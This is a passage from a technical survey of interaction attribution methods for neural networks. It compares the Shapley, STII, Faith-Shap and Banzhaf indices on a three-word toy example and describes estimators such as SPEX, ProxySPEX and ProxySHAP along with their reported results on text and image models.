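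$$\min_{I}\ \sum_{S}\mu(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le \ell} I(T)\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The weights are infinite for the empty and the full input, so the prediction must be exact for both, which guarantees efficiency. This is the only index defined by a best fit of this kind that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency.

For the toy game with ℓ = 2, the pairs score 6, 1 and 0, and the single words score −2, −3 and 2. The table compares the predictions of Faith-Shap and STII for each subset. Each prediction is the sum of the scores of all the groups in that subset.

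| Words kept | Score | Faith-Shap prediction | STII prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| impress | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| never, fails | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| never, impress | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| fails, impress | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| all three | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Faith-Shap is wrong by 1 in six places, for a total squared error of 6. STII is exact for single words but wrong by 2 for every pair, for a total of 12. The better fit requires changing the single scores. Each word loses a sixth of the three-way dividend, so "never" scores −2 although the model gives it −1 when it is alone. With a large enough three-way interaction, a word that is positive alone would receive a negative score. Dhamdhere and colleagues made this objection to the repaired Shapley interaction index, and it applies equally to Faith-Shap. (For three features at order 2 the two methods give the same scores.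 With four or more they can differ.)

The scores also depend on the maximum order. "Never" receives 1.5 at order 1, −2 at order 2 and −1 at order 3. *Faith-Shap* presents this dependence as desirable, because explanations with different maximum orders have to divide the same total among different groups. A single-word score from an order-2 explanation is therefore a coefficient in a fitted formula and is meaningless without the pair scores.

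Order-2 Faith-Shap scores can fit a game well without showing whether it has a three-way interaction. The Faith-Shap predictions in the table form a value function with no three-way interaction, yet its order-2 scores are identical to those of the toy game. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that Faith-Shap of order k is reliable for testing any hypothesis about a class of models only if those models contain no interactions among more than k features. Their proof concerns conditional replacement. They add that, in this setting, the scores cannot distinguish features that reinforce each other from features that carry the same information.

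### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight:

$$I_{\mathrm{Bz}}(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S v(T).$$

The Banzhaf interaction index is the expected interaction when each of the other features is kept independently with probability 1/2. With three words, it gives the pairs 6, 1 and 0, the same values as the Shapley interaction index. The single words receive 1, −0.5 and 2, which add up to 2.5 instead of 4, so efficiency fails even at order 1.

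In exchange, the Banzhaf index behaves consistently when features merge. If "never fails" becomes one feature, its Banzhaf score is 0.5, the sum of the two words' separate scores, 1 and −0.5. This property is called 2-efficiency. The Shapley value lacks it, since the merged feature's value is also 0.5 but the two words' separate values sum to 1.5. Banzhaf interactions are 2-efficient too. The merged feature's interaction with "impress" is 1, the sum of the separate interactions, 1 and 0, whereas the STII scores for the same pairs sum to −1. A researcher who needs to move between tokens, words and phrases may care more about 2-efficiency than about scores that add up to the output. No index can have both, because at order 1 only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency and the other standard axioms, and it is not 2-efficient.

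The best-fit version, Faith-Banzhaf, weights all subsets equally and doesn't require an exact match anywhere. In the toy game it is wrong by 0.75 on each of the eight subsets, including the empty and the full input. Its total squared error is 4.5, smaller than Faith-Shap's, but it predicts 3.25 for the phrase the researcher wants to explain.

### Why the sign can change

All the order-2 scores for the toy game are below, with the dividends for comparison.

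| Group | Dividend | Shapley interaction | STII | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| fails | −2 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| impress | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| never, fails | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| never, impress | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| fails, impress | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −2 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 9.5 |

The interaction of "never" and "impress" is negative, zero or positive depending on how the measure averages over contexts, the sets of other words that are kept. If each other word is kept with probability p, the pair's expected interaction is −2 + 6p, which changes sign at p = 1/3. The dividend sets p to 0, which gives −2, and the Banzhaf index sets it to 1/2, which gives 1. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that the Shapley interaction index averages evenly over all values of p, for groups of any size, so it also gives 1 here. For pairs,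 STII weights each p by 2(1 − p), which favours small contexts. The average p is then 1/3, and the interaction is 0. Faith-Shap weights each p by 6p(1 − p), which favours medium-sized contexts. Its average p is 1/2, so it gives 1.

With more features, the weights spread further apart. For a pair in a 20-word text, these are the chances that an index takes the interaction from a context with none, half or all of the other 18 words:

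| Index | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| STII, order 2 | 10% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1.4% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| Banzhaf | 0.0004% | 18.5% | 0.0004% |

STII depends most on heavily masked text, where a network's behaviour is least relevant to ordinary reviews. The Banzhaf index gives almost no weight to nearly complete or nearly empty text. A researcher who mainly cares about the original sentence may prefer the pairwise difference in the full context, which is 9, 4 and 3 for the three pairs of the toy game. This difference describes only the context that occurred. The researcher can also report the interaction separately for each context size, which the section on hierarchies covers.

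The same differences appear in how much of a larger group's dividend each pair receives. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tabulates these shares for the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, and the shares for the other indices follow from their definitions. Each pair in a group of t features receives the following share of the group's dividend.

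| Index | Share | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/(t − 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| STII, order 2 | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 6/(t(t + 1)) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(t − 2) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

If a network had no interactions above order 2, all four indices would give the same pair scores. Disagreement between them is therefore evidence of higher-order interactions, if the estimates are accurate.

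*Faith-Shap* gives an example in which this matters. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each participant contributes 1 unit, but friction between each pair of participants reduces the total by 0.1 units. The paper argues that a sensible pair score should be close to −0.1. The Faith-Shap index gives −0.091 and Banzhaf −0.113, while the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and STII gives +0.1. The scores differ because a pair's interaction depends on how many others are present, and the indices weight these cases differently. The interaction is 1.9 with nobody else present, because neither person can do the task alone, −1.1 with one other person, and −0.1 with two or more. STII gives the most weight to the first case.

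A second example in the paper reverses the signs. The first member of a family to run a wind turbine pays nothing, because the family already owns one, and further members benefit from bulk discounts. STII gives each pair −0.29 and the Shapley interaction index −0.12, while Faith-Shap gives 0.07 and Banzhaf 0.09. Both examples have a special rule for very small groups, so they favour indices that give small contexts little weight. They do not show that these indices are better for studying how a feature behaves alone.

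Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority vote to argue the other way. With three voters, STII gives each voter 0 and each pair 1/3, which matches their intuition that a majority is all about interaction. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0 and the three voters together −2, which they consider unintuitive. But two voters have an interaction of 1 when the third is absent, since each needs the other, and −1 when the third is present, since either is enough. The pair's 0 is the average of these two values, and the −2 is the change from 1 to −1 when the third voter is added. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0, and it gives each voter 1/3, because the best order-2 approximation of a three-person majority contains no interactions.

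*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows that, under both STII and Faith-Shap, a feature's own score plus half of each of its pair scores equals its Shapley value. For "fails", STII gives −2 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 0 and Faith-Shap gives −3 + 3 + 0 = 0. Both sums show how the word's large effects cancel to give a Shapley value of zero, though the two indices assign different scores to the word itself.

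### Signed and unsigned scores

A signed score is needed to predict an output or check that scores add up. It can also distinguish complements from substitutes, but only together with the scores of the single features, because a positive interaction can come from features that reverse each other's effect or from features that are redundant. *Faith-Shap* applied its index to a BERT classifier of film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the interaction between "never" and "forgot" was 0.818. Each word was negative alone, but together they made the review positive. In "Truly appalling waste of space", a negative review, the interaction between "appalling" and "waste" was also positive, at 0.357, most likely because the second insult added little to the first.

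An unsigned score suits questions about strength, such as which pairs to study first or whether grammatically close words interact more, because complements and substitutes would cancel if signed scores were averaged over many sentences. The sign has to be removed before the index is averaged over contexts, since interactions can cancel there too. For "fails" and "impress", squaring before averaging gives 9, but removing the sign after averaging still gives 0.

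Squaring interaction estimates from a random sample biases the scores upward. Errors above and below the true value tend to cancel in a signed average, but their squares are all positive, so pairs that do not interact still receive positive scores, which grow with the noise. An unsigned score therefore needs a comparison with pairs known not to interact, or a correction for sampling error.

### Gradient-based measures

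The indices so far compare a feature's presence with its absence. Gradient-based measures instead move the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and track how the output responds. Integrated Gradients, the best-known method for single features, follows a straight line from the baseline x̃ to the input x and adds up the slope of the model f with respect to feature i:

$$a_i=(x_i-\tilde x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\tilde x+t(x-\tilde x))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

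These scores sum to f(x) − f(x̃). Each score is itself a function of the input, so the method can also explain the score. Integrated Hessians does this by applying Integrated Gradients twice. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, write the result for two different features as

$$a_{ij}=(x_i-\tilde x_i)(x_j-\tilde x_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f(\tilde x+st(x-\tilde x))}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,ds\,dt.$$

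The second derivative measures how the slope for one feature changes with the other, so it is a continuous counterpart of the pairwise difference.

Applying Integrated Gradients twice assigns part of each interaction to terms that should describe single features. Baniecki and colleagues consider f = x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero. The pair's dividend and STII score are both I, where I is the product term x₁x₂². Integrated Gradients credits the first feature with x₁ + I/3 and the second with 2I/3. The second application splits the I part of each credit in the same 1:2 ratio. The two cross terms receive 2I/9 each, or 4I/9 in total, and the other 5I/9 goes to the single-feature terms. This includes 4I/9 for the second feature, which has no separate effect in f.

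They avoid this leak by keeping feature i present while other features come and go, then computing the Shapley value of each feature j for the credit that i receives. If the credit comes from Integrated Gradients, the influence of x₂ on the credit of x₁ is I/3, the reverse influence is 2I/3, and the separate terms are x₁ and 0. The two influences differ because x₂ is squared, which makes Integrated Gradients give it twice as much credit. If the credit comes from Shapley values, the two influences are equal and sum to the STII score. The method works with any attribution rule, including those that use attention inside a transformer. But a directional score describes how one feature changes another's credit under that rule, so it doesn't show the order in which the network processes the features.

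Integrated Hessians also requires informative second derivatives. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A network of such units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the edges, where they do not exist. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with a baseline of zero and both features equal to 1, the pairwise difference is 1, but the Hessian formula gives 0. Differentiating the Integrated Gradients scores directly, without the formula, gives about 0.17 for each cross term, still far from 1. Researchers can replace ReLU with a smooth unit, but the scores then describe a modified network.

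The straight path is a further assumption. The point halfway between a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) and an all-zero baseline usually corresponds to no word. The gradient path therefore passes through inputs that no text could produce. Masked texts are also unusual, but they are made from real tokens.

Butler and colleagues extend the method to larger groups by applying Integrated Gradients three or more times. Summing the third-order scores over one feature gives the second-order scores, and summing again gives the first-order ones, so all levels are consistent. At higher orders, more of an interaction's effect is assigned to combinations that repeat a feature. For a pure product x₁x₂x₃ with a baseline of zero, each of the 27 ordered combinations of three features (repeats allowed) receives 1/27 of the effect. Only six of them contain three different features,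 so under a quarter of the effect appears as a three-way interaction.

Their experiment used 500 noisy samples from a known function of eight features, containing two three-way products and one two-way product. They trained a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, on these samples, and the scores recovered the function's structure. This is a fair test of the mathematics in the setting where it should work, but it provides little evidence about ReLU networks or text, where the assumptions fail.

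### Archipelago: two contexts instead of all

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, which detects which features interact and separately measures a feature group's effect on the output. An interaction index combines these two tasks.

The detector squares the pairwise difference before averaging. Ideally it would average over all contexts, each equally likely, which would be an unsigned counterpart of the Banzhaf index. Because that is too expensive, it uses only two contexts, the full input and the baseline:

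$$\bar\omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\big(\omega_{ij}(x^\star)+\omega_{ij}(x')\big).$$

Here x* is the input, x′ is the baseline, and ω is the squared pairwise difference divided by the squared size of the change in each feature. For words that are either present or absent, this size is 1. The toy game has only two contexts per pair, so the score omits none. "Never" and "fails" score (3² + 9²)/2 = 45, "never" and "impress" score 10, and "fails" and "impress" score 9. The last pair, which receives zero from three of the indices above, is now clearly an interaction. With 20 words, the detector needs 422 runs of the network to score all 190 pairs, while evaluating every subset of words would take over a million.

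The shortcut assumes that no interaction among more than three features depends specifically on a mixture of real features and stand-ins. Tsang and colleagues justify this with a review that contains "bad terrible awful horrible", where blanking some of the words should not create a special effect among the blanks and the remaining words. This is plausible if the stand-in is neutral, but the previous section gave reasons to doubt that it is. The assumption can also fail when one word blocks the effect of others. Suppose three features have a joint effect only when a fourth is absent. The detector gives the first two a score of zero, because the third is missing in the baseline context and the fourth is present in the full context. Running the detector in a few random contexts would be a check that takes little compute.

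To answer the second question, Archipelago scores a group with everything else masked and subtracts the baseline score. In the toy game, "never fails" receives 0. Tsang and colleagues argue that readers expect this kind of score. If "bad" and "awful" both make a review negative, STII can give the pair a positive score because the words are partly redundant, but people would expect a negative one. This argument is about presentation. It doesn't make the positive score wrong, because an interaction excludes each word's separate effect.

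Archipelago merges any pairs that share a feature so that the groups do not overlap and their effects add up to the output. In the toy game every pair interacts, so merging produces one group of three words with a score of 4, which is the score of the phrase.

### Matching the index to the question

Faith-Shap is a reasonable first choice for most studies of feature pairs in a trained network, because researchers can use its scores to predict the network's outputs on new masked inputs and then check those predictions. The next section explains how to run that test and how to estimate the scores without evaluating every subset of features, for example by using a Fourier representation.

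| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| What does a group add beyond its parts when everything else is masked? | Dividend | Depends on inputs far from natural text |
| Do two features interact in the original input? | Pairwise difference in the full context | Describes one context only |
| How strongly do two features interact on average, over contexts of every size? | Shapley interaction index | Scores do not add up to the output |
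| How much of the output comes from features alone, and how much from combinations? | STII | Top-order scores absorb all larger interactions |
| Which formula with pairs best reproduces the masked outputs? | Faith-Shap | Single scores have no meaning without the pair scores |
| Will scores stay consistent when tokens merge into words? | Banzhaf interaction index | Scores do not add up, and nearly complete inputs hardly count |
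| Which pairs interact at all, in either direction? | Archipelago's detector | Misses interactions that appear only in partial contexts |
| How does the output respond as continuous features change together? | Integrated Hessians or its higher-order extension | Needs a smooth model and underestimates interactions |
| How does one feature change the credit given to another? | Directional scores of Baniecki and colleagues | Depends on the underlying attribution rule |

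## Estimating interactions and checking the estimate on unseen masks

An exact Faith-Shap score, like most of the scores in the previous section, depends on the model's output for every subset of features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. At ten runs per second, a 20-word text would take 29 hours and a 30-word text more than three years. The number of scores also grows, roughly as nᵈ for groups of up to d features. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. For all but the shortest inputs, researchers therefore estimate the scores from a sample of masks and check the estimate on other masks.

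### Exact scores for a few features

Five features have only 32 combinations, so every one can be run. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this with five blocks of instructions in the prompt of an AI agent, a language model that works on a task in several steps. The blocks covered planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. For each combination, Liu ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the same 100 questions from HotpotQA, the Wikipedia test mentioned earlier. The value v(S) was the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the words of an answer match the correct answer.

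The exact Shapley values were 0.177 for tool use, 0.028 for reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Tool use alone scored 0.284. Adding only reasoning lowered the score to 0.217 and adding only reflection lowered it to 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271. The three-way dividend of tool use, reasoning and reflection was 0.175, the largest interaction Liu found.

These scores have no error from sampling masks, but each of the 32 outputs is noisy. When Liu resampled the questions, the 95% interval for the dividend ran from 0.004 to 0.352. Liu also repeated 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds. With tool use present, the pairwise difference between reasoning and reflection was 0.126 in the first run but 0.045 when averaged over the ten seeds.

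Liu then fitted two surrogates, simple functions of the masks that approximate the model's masked outputs. The additive surrogate sums a number for each block, and the pairwise surrogate also includes a number for each pair. The pairwise surrogate explained 93.7% of the variance in the 32 scores and the additive one 91.6%. When Liu left out each combination in turn and predicted it from the other 31, the pairwise surrogate dropped to 74.8% and the additive one only to 87.2%. The pairwise surrogate has 16 coefficients for 32 scores, so it had partly fitted noise. Liu concludes that the effects of the blocks are mainly additive, but the result may only show that 32 noisy scores are too few to estimate ten pairwise terms.

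### Sampling and regression

SHAP-IQ (Fumagalli et al., 2023) is a general estimator that uses every sampled output in its estimate for every group of features. The simplest case is the Banzhaf interaction of a pair. The estimator draws masks at random, multiplies each output by 4 if the mask keeps both features or neither and by −4 if it keeps exactly one, and averages the results. Over the eight masks of the toy game, this average is 6 for "never" and "fails", which is the exact value. Other indices need different weights, and the estimator divides each mask's weight by the probability of drawing that mask.

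The method is fast, but Thies and colleagues point out that its variance grows with the square of the outputs' size. With 1,000 random masks from the toy game, the standard error for the interaction between "never" and "fails" is 0.18. Adding 10 to all eight scores changes no interaction, but it raises this standard error to 1.3. Higher-order estimates are also noisier. Without the added 10, the standard error for the three-way interaction is 0.49.

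KernelSHAP-IQ, a relative of SHAP-IQ, estimates all group scores together by weighted regression. Thies and colleagues describe it as accurate but slow, because it needs enough masks to fit every coefficient. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at about 20 features, although the limit depends on group size. In their tests on film reviews, they could fit groups of up to four words in texts of up to 15 words, groups of three in texts of up to 31, and pairs in texts of up to 63.

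### A Fourier transform over masks

SPEX, the algorithm of Kang and colleagues, avoids listing all the groups. It represents the value function by Fourier coefficients, one for each subset T of the features:

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T).$$

Each coefficient compares the masks that keep an even number of the features in T with the masks that keep an odd number. The squared coefficients, excluding the one for the empty set, sum to the variance of the outputs over all masks. The coefficients for the toy game are as follows.

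| Group | Fourier coefficient | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | – |
| never | −0.5 | 6% |
| fails | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| impress | −1 | 24% |
| never, fails | 1.5 | 54% |
| never, impress | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| fails, impress | 0 | 0% |
| never, fails, impress | −0.75 | 13% |

Three coefficients account for 91% of the variance. SPEX depends on sparsity, a stronger version of this pattern in which only a few of the 2ⁿ coefficients are large. It works best when the large coefficients belong to small groups.

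Dividends can also be sparse, but they are harder to estimate from noisy outputs. A five-feature dividend adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so an error of 0.01 in each can add up to 0.32. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so the same errors can change it by at most 0.01. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on dividends failed in practice because of this sensitivity to noise.

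### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX begins by tying features together. With eight switches, for example, each switch is wired to a random half of the words, and flipping it toggles those words between kept and masked. The switches have 256 settings, so they produce 256 masks, however long the text is. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, each of which is the sum of the coefficients of many groups. This mixing, called aliasing, is usually a nuisance in signal processing, but SPEX uses it deliberately. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums will contain only one large coefficient.

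The toy game shows how to recognise such a sum. One switch now controls "never" and "fails" together, and another controls "impress". The four masks score 0, 0, 3 and 4, and transforming these scores gives the four sums below. The last column shows the same experiment with "never" toggled in every mask.

| Coefficients in the sum | Sum | Sum with "never" toggled |
|---|---|---|
| none; never, fails | 1.75 | −1.25 |
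| never; fails | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| impress; all three words | −1.75 | −0.25 |
| never, impress; fails, impress | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Toggling a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains it and leaves the others alone. In the last row only the sign changes, which is what a single coefficient would do, and the reversal means that its group contains "never". The coefficient of 0.25 therefore belongs to "never" and "impress". In the other rows the size changes, so those sums mix several coefficients. (The toy game is too small for any saving, since the two experiments use all eight masks.)

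SPEX toggles a chosen set of words in each shift, because toggling one word at a time would take 1,000 such experiments for a 1,000-word text. The sign then indicates whether the hidden group contains an even or an odd number of words from that set. SPEX takes the sets from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that adds check bits to a message so that a receiver can locate a few flipped bits. The words in the hidden group correspond to the flipped bits, and the signs correspond to the check bits.

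Kang and colleagues use a code that corrects up to five errors and needs about 5 × log₂ n shifts, or 55 for slightly over 1,000 words. Each word in the group counts as an error, and so does each sign that noise reverses. The decoder can therefore always identify a group of three words with up to two reversed signs, but it is only guaranteed to identify a group of five if no signs are reversed. When basic decoding fails, SPEX tries again with the least certain signs flipped.

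The last step is message passing. SPEX uses three random wirings of the switches, so each coefficient appears in one sum per wiring. Once SPEX has identified a coefficient in one sum, it subtracts that coefficient from the other two sums that contain it. A sum that mixed two large coefficients may then contain only one, which SPEX can decode. SPEX repeats this process until it finds no new coefficients.

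For 1,000 words, SPEX needs 3 wirings × 256 masks × 56 versions (55 shifts and the unshifted original), or 43,008 model runs. Kang and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis for future work, so SPEX has no proven error bound for these tasks. The algorithm they developed it from failed on every problem in their paper.

### Boosted trees as a stand-in for the model

Tens of thousands of runs are expensive for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number by relying on a second regularity, that large groups with strong coefficients usually contain smaller groups with strong coefficients. (This Butler is a co-author of SPEX, not the Butler who extended Integrated Gradients.) ProxySPEX has four steps:

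1. Draw masks uniformly at random and run the model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Each tree predicts an output by asking whether particular features are present, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data, selects the depth and number of trees.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough for film reviews and image captions.
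4. Optionally, refit the selected coefficients to the model's outputs by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

The third step is exact and needs no further runs of the model. For example, a tree that splits only on "never" might predict the toy game's averages, −0.25 when the word is masked and 0.75 when it is kept. The constant coefficient is half the sum of these values, 0.25, and the coefficient for "never" is half the difference (masked minus kept), −0.5. Both match the table above. If the tree also splits on "fails" in either branch, applying the same rule from the bottom of the tree upwards gives a coefficient for the pair.

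Trees can miss some interactions because they grow by splitting on one feature at a time. Suppose the output depends only on whether the number of kept features in a group of five is even or odd. Splitting on any one of the five leaves the average output the same on both branches, so the split appears useless. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees performed poorly on a synthetic function made of ten such groups. SPEX can find an interaction even when smaller subsets of its features have no strong effect, but it needs more runs.

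### Converting the coefficients

Both algorithms return Fourier coefficients, which convert into the scores of the previous section without further runs:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Dividend:}\quad & m(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T)\\
\text{Banzhaf interaction:}\quad & I_{\mathrm{Bz}}(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\,F(S)\\
\text{Shapley value:}\quad & \phi(i)=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}\\
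\text{Shapley interaction:}\quad & I_{\mathrm{SII}}(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{\substack{T\supseteq S\\ |T|-|S|\ \text{even}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}
\end{aligned}$$

For "never" and "fails", the dividend is 4 × (1.5 − 0.75) = 3 and the Banzhaf interaction is 4 × 1.5 = 6. The Shapley value of "fails" is −2 × (0.25 − 0.75/3) = 0. STII and Faith-Shap scores follow from the dividends.

The published tables contain two errors. Kang and colleagues omit the factor −2 from the Shapley value in their summary table, though their full derivation includes it. Butler and colleagues give −2F(T) for Banzhaf interactions of every order, but this is correct only for single features.

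The conversion can also magnify errors. An error of 0.01 in a five-feature Fourier coefficient becomes an error of 0.32 in the dividend of that group. Scores for large groups therefore need much more accurate coefficients than scores for pairs.

### Proxies with a correction

ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions, which differ from the network's wherever the trees predict badly. ProxySHAP, the 2026 method of Thies and colleagues, can correct for this difference. Because the indices are linear, an interaction in the network equals the interaction in the trees plus the interaction in the residual, the part of each output that the trees fail to predict. ProxySHAP computes the trees' interaction exactly and estimates the residual's with SHAP-IQ's method. SHAP-IQ's noise depends on the size of the values it averages, so its estimates should be less noisy on small residuals than on the original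 outputs.

In the exact part, each leaf of a tree corresponds to a rule, such as "never" kept and "fails" masked, and a closed formula gives that rule's interactions. Adding these up over all the rules avoids the Fourier transform, whose worst-case computation quadruples with each extra level of the tree. This works for any index that can be written in terms of dividends, including the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices.

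The correction does not always help. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2 among n features, Thies and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of SHAP-IQ's method that grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. For pairs among 20 features, this ratio is small with a few thousand masks, but for triples among 100 features, it is 1 even with 10,000 masks. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Their method uses the same masks to fit the trees and to estimate the residual, so the proof does not apply exactly, but they found that reusing the masks improved accuracy.

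The tests of ProxySHAP covered 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs. Where possible, they compared its scores with exact interactions and measured the squared error relative to the size of the true scores. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX at small budgets and than KernelSHAP-IQ at large ones, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models for tabular data were boosted trees, which favours a tree-based method, but the advantage also held for transformers and other networks.

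The experiment on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, used 200 image–text pairs with about 60 to 72 features each and between 1,000 and 100,000 model runs. Exact interactions could not be computed, so the experiment tested the estimates by removing and inserting features in the order given by their scores and tracking the model's output. Uncorrected ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX and the regression method designed for this task. The correction did not improve the results and made the computation about ten times slower.

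### Predictive fit and the removal test

Exact scores are rarely available for long inputs, so most evaluations ask how well a surrogate v̂ predicts the model's outputs on masks that played no part in fitting it. The usual measure is R²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\big(v(S)-\hat v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S\big(v(S)-\bar v\big)^2}.$$

Here v̄ is the average output, and the sums run over random test masks. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. Many papers call this measure faithfulness, although it measures only how well the surrogate predicts outputs.

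A negative R² means that a surrogate predicts worse than always predicting the average, but the scores can still be correct. In the toy game, adding up the exact Shapley values gives an R² of −0.46. The best additive formula reaches 0.31, order-2 STII 0.64, Faith-Shap 0.82 and Faith-Banzhaf 0.87. The Shapley values do badly because they must add up to 4 for the full phrase, so they overestimate many partial phrases.

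The top-r removal test checks a more specific prediction, which is the surrogate's choice of the r features whose joint removal should change the output most. The researcher removes those features and runs the model. The score is the actual change divided by the size of the original output. When features interact, the r features with the largest separate scores may not be the best set to remove. For example, two redundant words may each have little effect when removed alone but a large effect when removed together. Butler and colleagues find the best set by integer programming, a standard technique for optimising yes-or-no choices.

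The removal test stays close to the original input when r is small, which makes it a useful complement to R². However, its score is divided by the original output. If that output is a logit, it can be close to zero, and then even a small change produces a large score. Comparisons should therefore use the same inputs and the same output for every method.

### Results for SPEX and ProxySPEX

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 HotpotQA examples and 100 examples from DROP, a reading test that requires counting, adding or sorting. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for the reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the questions. They measured R² on 10,000 random masks per example. The table shows some of their results, including those for the best method that gives one score per feature and the best interaction index they could compute.

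| Task and length | Model runs | SPEX | One score per feature | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 21,504 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 27,648–31,488 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Reviews, over 1,000 words | 43,008 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
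| DROP, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 21,504 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX runs on longer inputs than the other interaction methods can handle, but it does not clearly beat them on shorter ones. Its score of 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words is little evidence that it predicts unseen masks well. A 14-word text has only 16,384 masks, fewer than SPEX's budget, so most of the test masks were already in the sample used to fit SPEX.

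SPEX leaves much of the variance unexplained on long inputs. If an additive formula explains 59% of the variance for the longest reviews, interactions account for roughly the other 41%, and SPEX recovers only 12 of those 41 percentage points. For reviews of 64 to 127 words, it recovers 21 of 34. The surrogates are also very sparse, with an average of 82 coefficients for reviews of over 1,000 words, so most words in those reviews received no score.

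In the removal test, SPEX matched pairwise methods on reviews with 32 to 63 words and beat every other method on HotpotQA and DROP inputs of that length. On longer inputs, it beat the methods that give one score per feature.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with the LASSO, a regression that gives each feature one coefficient and sets many of them to zero. They used 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, 50 DROP examples of 256 to 512 words, and 50 captioned images with 60 to 85 features. For the two question-answering tasks, they report using Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text but one with 3 billion in the appendix. The budget for n features was α·n·log₂ n runs, with α between 2 and 8. At α = 8, this is about 3,100 runs for 64 sentences and 36,900 for 512 words.

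On 1,000 test masks per example, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than the LASSO's, averaged over the datasets. On reviews and images, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. In the removal test at α = 8, ProxySPEX found more influential sets of features than the LASSO on all four tasks, while SPEX did so only on reviews. The method also works on a network's internal parts, and a later section covers its use on attention heads.

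### What a high R² leaves open

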